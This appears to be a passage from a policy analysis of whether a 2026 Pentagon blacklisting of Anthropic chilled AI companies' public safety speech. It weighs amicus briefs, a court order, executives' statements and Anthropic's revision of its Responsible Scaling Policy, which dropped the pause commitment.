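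If companies were holding back for political reasons, those with large federal contracts would probably have cut back their public statements about AI's risks after February 2026 more than those without. They would probably also have loosened their usage restrictions, perhaps even where no customer had asked them to. Criticism would probably have come less from named executives and more from trade groups, anonymous sources and employees speaking for themselves.

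Silence caused by political pressure is hard to detect, because there is no record of testimony that nobody gave and a frightened company has good reason to deny its fear. Researchers could count the warnings in executives' speeches before and after the blacklisting, but other events also affected how much executives said. For example, AI agents hacked outside companies in 2026, which gave executives a new reason to discuss danger.

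In September 2026, Anthropic was still the only American company ever to receive a supply chain risk designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. This may be because its treatment scared other companies into agreeing, or because they were willing to agree anyway.

### What the friend-of-the-court briefs show

The most direct claims of a chilling effect come from friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders submit to help a judge. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*. They warned that the government's measures would chill "professional debate" among the people best placed to understand how AI could cause a catastrophe. A group of investors who choose companies partly for their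 values similarly argued that the measures would suppress speech they needed to decide where to invest.

Most of the other briefs were about different harms. Small developers did not know whether they could still use Claude Code, or even open-source libraries containing code that Claude had written. Former military leaders warned of damage to readiness. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) and the Center for Democracy & Technology stressed the value of Anthropic's campaign for limits on AI surveillance. Law360 also lists briefs from a federal employees' union and a group of Catholic moral theologians.

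Opposition to the blacklisting crossed political lines. The libertarian Cato Institute signed FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), which defends Anthropic on free-speech grounds. But the number of briefs doesn't show how many people fell silent, because the most frightened people would not have signed one. The AI employees filed their brief less than two weeks after the blacklisting, so they were mostly predicting a chilling effect on speech.

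The list of companies that put their own names on a brief is more informative. Altman did not sign the employees' brief, although he publicly opposed the blacklisting, according to Newswav. TechNet, CCIA and two other trade groups filed jointly, which let their members object without identifying themselves. Fear of government retaliation could explain this, but companies seldom go to court for a competitor even when they have nothing to fear.

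Microsoft, a large contractor, is the clearest exception. On March 10 it filed a court brief in its own name opposing the Pentagon (Microsoft, 2026), and in May the Pentagon still included it among the eight companies cleared for classified work. Microsoft was partly protecting its own business. The Decoder's *Microsoft and rival AI researchers unite to back Anthropic* describes Microsoft's argument that Claude was built into products it sold to the military.

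Some tech employees took a stronger stand than their employers. Nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their bosses to refuse the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. In another letter, tech workers asked Google, Microsoft and Amazon to disclose more about their contracts with immigration agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*. Google still took classified work two months later.

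### What Judge Lin found

In her March order, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California included "the chilling of open discussion about important topics in AI safety" among the harms to the public. This is the strongest official support for the argument that political conditions discourage discussion of AI safety, but she did not measure how much discussion had stopped.

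A retaliation claim requires measures that would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and the government did not dispute that its measures would. Anthropic did not have to show that it had stopped speaking, and it had not. On the effect on others, Judge Lin relied on the briefs, including the one from the AI employees, which she found credible. Her order therefore supports the view that the punishment was severe enough to silence an ordinary speaker, but it does not identify anyone who was silenced.

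### Executives kept talking about danger

The best evidence against the idea that political pressure broadly deters AI developers from speaking about safety came on September 12, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown. All three worked for companies with Pentagon business and knew what had happened to Anthropic, and the administration had made its preference for speed obvious.

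They had some protection. Lin had ruled for Anthropic two weeks earlier. They also spoke within hours of each other, which made it harder to punish one of them for the opinion alone. Altman and Musk were on better terms with Trump than Amodei, whom the president's allies singled out for attack. That would do little to protect a small company with no access to the president.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions to admit outside assessors are weaker evidence. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations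 publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

The two companies' decisions to invite in outsiders who might publish evidence of danger suggest that they were not trying to avoid all talk of it. But the decisions do not show whether the companies would continue with safety work that Trump opposed, because he had publicly endorsed this work and the White House accord of September 29 had already called for independent auditors.

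### Usage restrictions changed more than speech

Developers gave up more in their contracts than in their public statements. The eight companies cleared for classified work in May had all accepted lawful operational use, and any company negotiating after February knew what the Pentagon had done to Anthropic for refusing.

But fear of being punished like Anthropic cannot explain why developers began to relax their military restrictions, because they did so at least a year before the blacklisting. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military uses in January 2024, while Biden was president. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and said that democracies should lead.

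Companies may also have made some later concessions simply to comply with Trump's June memorandum, which limits every military vendor's control over deployed models, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The blacklisting probably made refusal less attractive, but it is unclear by how much, because most of the other companies had never publicly said they would refuse.

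### Anthropic's February policy revision

On February 24, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is the company's voluntary plan for preventing its models from causing a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. If Anthropic could not put them in place, it was supposed to pause.

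Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compared the old and new policies for GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance. Their main findings were:

| Subject | Earlier policy | Policy from February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall behind a model's abilities | Pause development and release, with an exception if rivals lacked similar safeguards | No commitment to pause |
| Stronger security against theft by states | Anthropic's own commitment for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
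| Existing protections against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Public reporting | Reports on individual models | Also a risk report every three to six months |
| Future safety goals | Requirements tied to levels of capability | A public roadmap that is not binding |

The loss of the pause commitment matters most, because breaking a public promise would have embarrassed Anthropic, and an actual pause might have persuaded governments that the danger was serious. Williams and Freund also worried that the 11 other companies with similar policies would use the change as an excuse to weaken them. But they thought Anthropic was unlikely to keep the old promise, and on balance preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that many close observers were harsher and considered the company's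 commitments broken.

### The company's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the revision, which weakened a safety commitment. The first was that tests often could not establish whether a model had become dangerous enough to require stronger safeguards. The second was that some of the safeguards were too hard for one company to achieve alone, and the third was "an anti-regulatory political climate".

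However, the political condition Anthropic described was a lack of rules for its competitors, which is different from fear of punishment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. A law that made every developer pause under the same conditions would remove that problem. Without such a law, Anthropic would put itself at a disadvantage by pausing alone and might not make the world any safer.

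Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave much the same explanation to *Time*. He said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also suggested that no company could slow down by itself without help from regulators.

Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high danger threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work on it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed it (Karnofsky, 2026). He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments, but he wanted its staff to be able to report a high risk without automatically triggering a pause.

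This criticism of the old policy is fair, but also convenient for the company. A restaurant owner might hide a rat if reporting it meant closing for a year, but inspectors would not normally solve that by letting the restaurant stay open whatever they found. Anthropic responds to the problem by publishing its reasoning so that outsiders can judge it. This depends heavily on the company reporting honestly, because the new policy requires outside review only in certain cases.

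### Can anyone link the revision to the Pentagon dispute?

The shared date is the main evidence for a link. Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports that an anonymous source told CNN the revision was unrelated to the Pentagon talks, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying that it had given way. SouthGATV's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* reports that Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, thought the change reflected confidence in the product more than military pressure.

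The longer timeline is better evidence against a link. Karnofsky wrote that he had been pushing for the change for about a year, so he began months before the Pentagon asked for the all-lawful-uses term. Anthropic had also revised the policy three times before, and its list of versions shows three more by the end of May. With so many revisions, a coincidence of dates is less surprising, though the February revision was by far the largest.

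The content of the change to the Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't look like a concession to the Pentagon either. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove two limits from its usage policy, while the Responsible Scaling Policy governs which models Anthropic trains and how it protects them. Hegseth had not publicly asked Anthropic to drop its pause commitment, and two days after the company dropped it, Amodei refused Hegseth's public demand to remove the two limits.

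The dispute might still have affected the timing or the wording, since executives under pressure from the government may have been less willing to keep an expensive promise. Only internal drafts and emails could show whether it did. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic would probably have made most of these changes without the dispute.

### Campaign money

Companies can also respond to political pressure by trying to change who holds office. Leading the Future, a group that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Duffy and Eadicicco reported that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

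Anthropic's gift was less than a day's revenue at the rate it was earning at the end of 2025, and only a fifth of what its opponents started with. But the company announced it in February 2026, while it was arguing with the Pentagon and after months of attacks from White House officials. A company trying to avoid their anger would have waited or kept quiet. Because the gift came before the blacklisting, it shows that Anthropic defied earlier pressure, but not how it reacted to being punished.

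Leading the Future's money could also deter legislators who want to regulate AI. They have to consider the advertisements that a group with $100 million could run against them, even if it never runs any, so the group can influence votes without spending much on any particular race.

Democrats won the House in November 2026, but the result does not show whether Leading the Future's or Public First Action's spending worked. Both groups supported candidates from each party, and voters had many other issues to consider. A better test would compare close races in which one of the groups spent heavily with similar races in which neither did. It would also include how the winners later voted on AI, which donors care about more than which party holds the seat.

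### Politics, competition and cost

Political pressure best explains the military contract terms. The Pentagon demanded a specific change and threatened a specific penalty, and companies that wanted the work accepted most of what it asked. Competition added to this pressure because each developer knew that a rival could take the contract.

Competition and cost explain Anthropic's safety policy better than political conditions do. A pause could have lost the company customers and its place among the leading developers, regardless of the president's views. No company could put some of the strongest safeguards in place, either. Anthropic cited a finding by the research organization RAND that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

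The administration still influenced Anthropic's decision to weaken its pause commitment, because it opposed rules that would also have bound Anthropic's competitors. That opposition may have contributed more to the decision than the administration's threats against the company did. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own reasoning implied that it should push harder for such rules.
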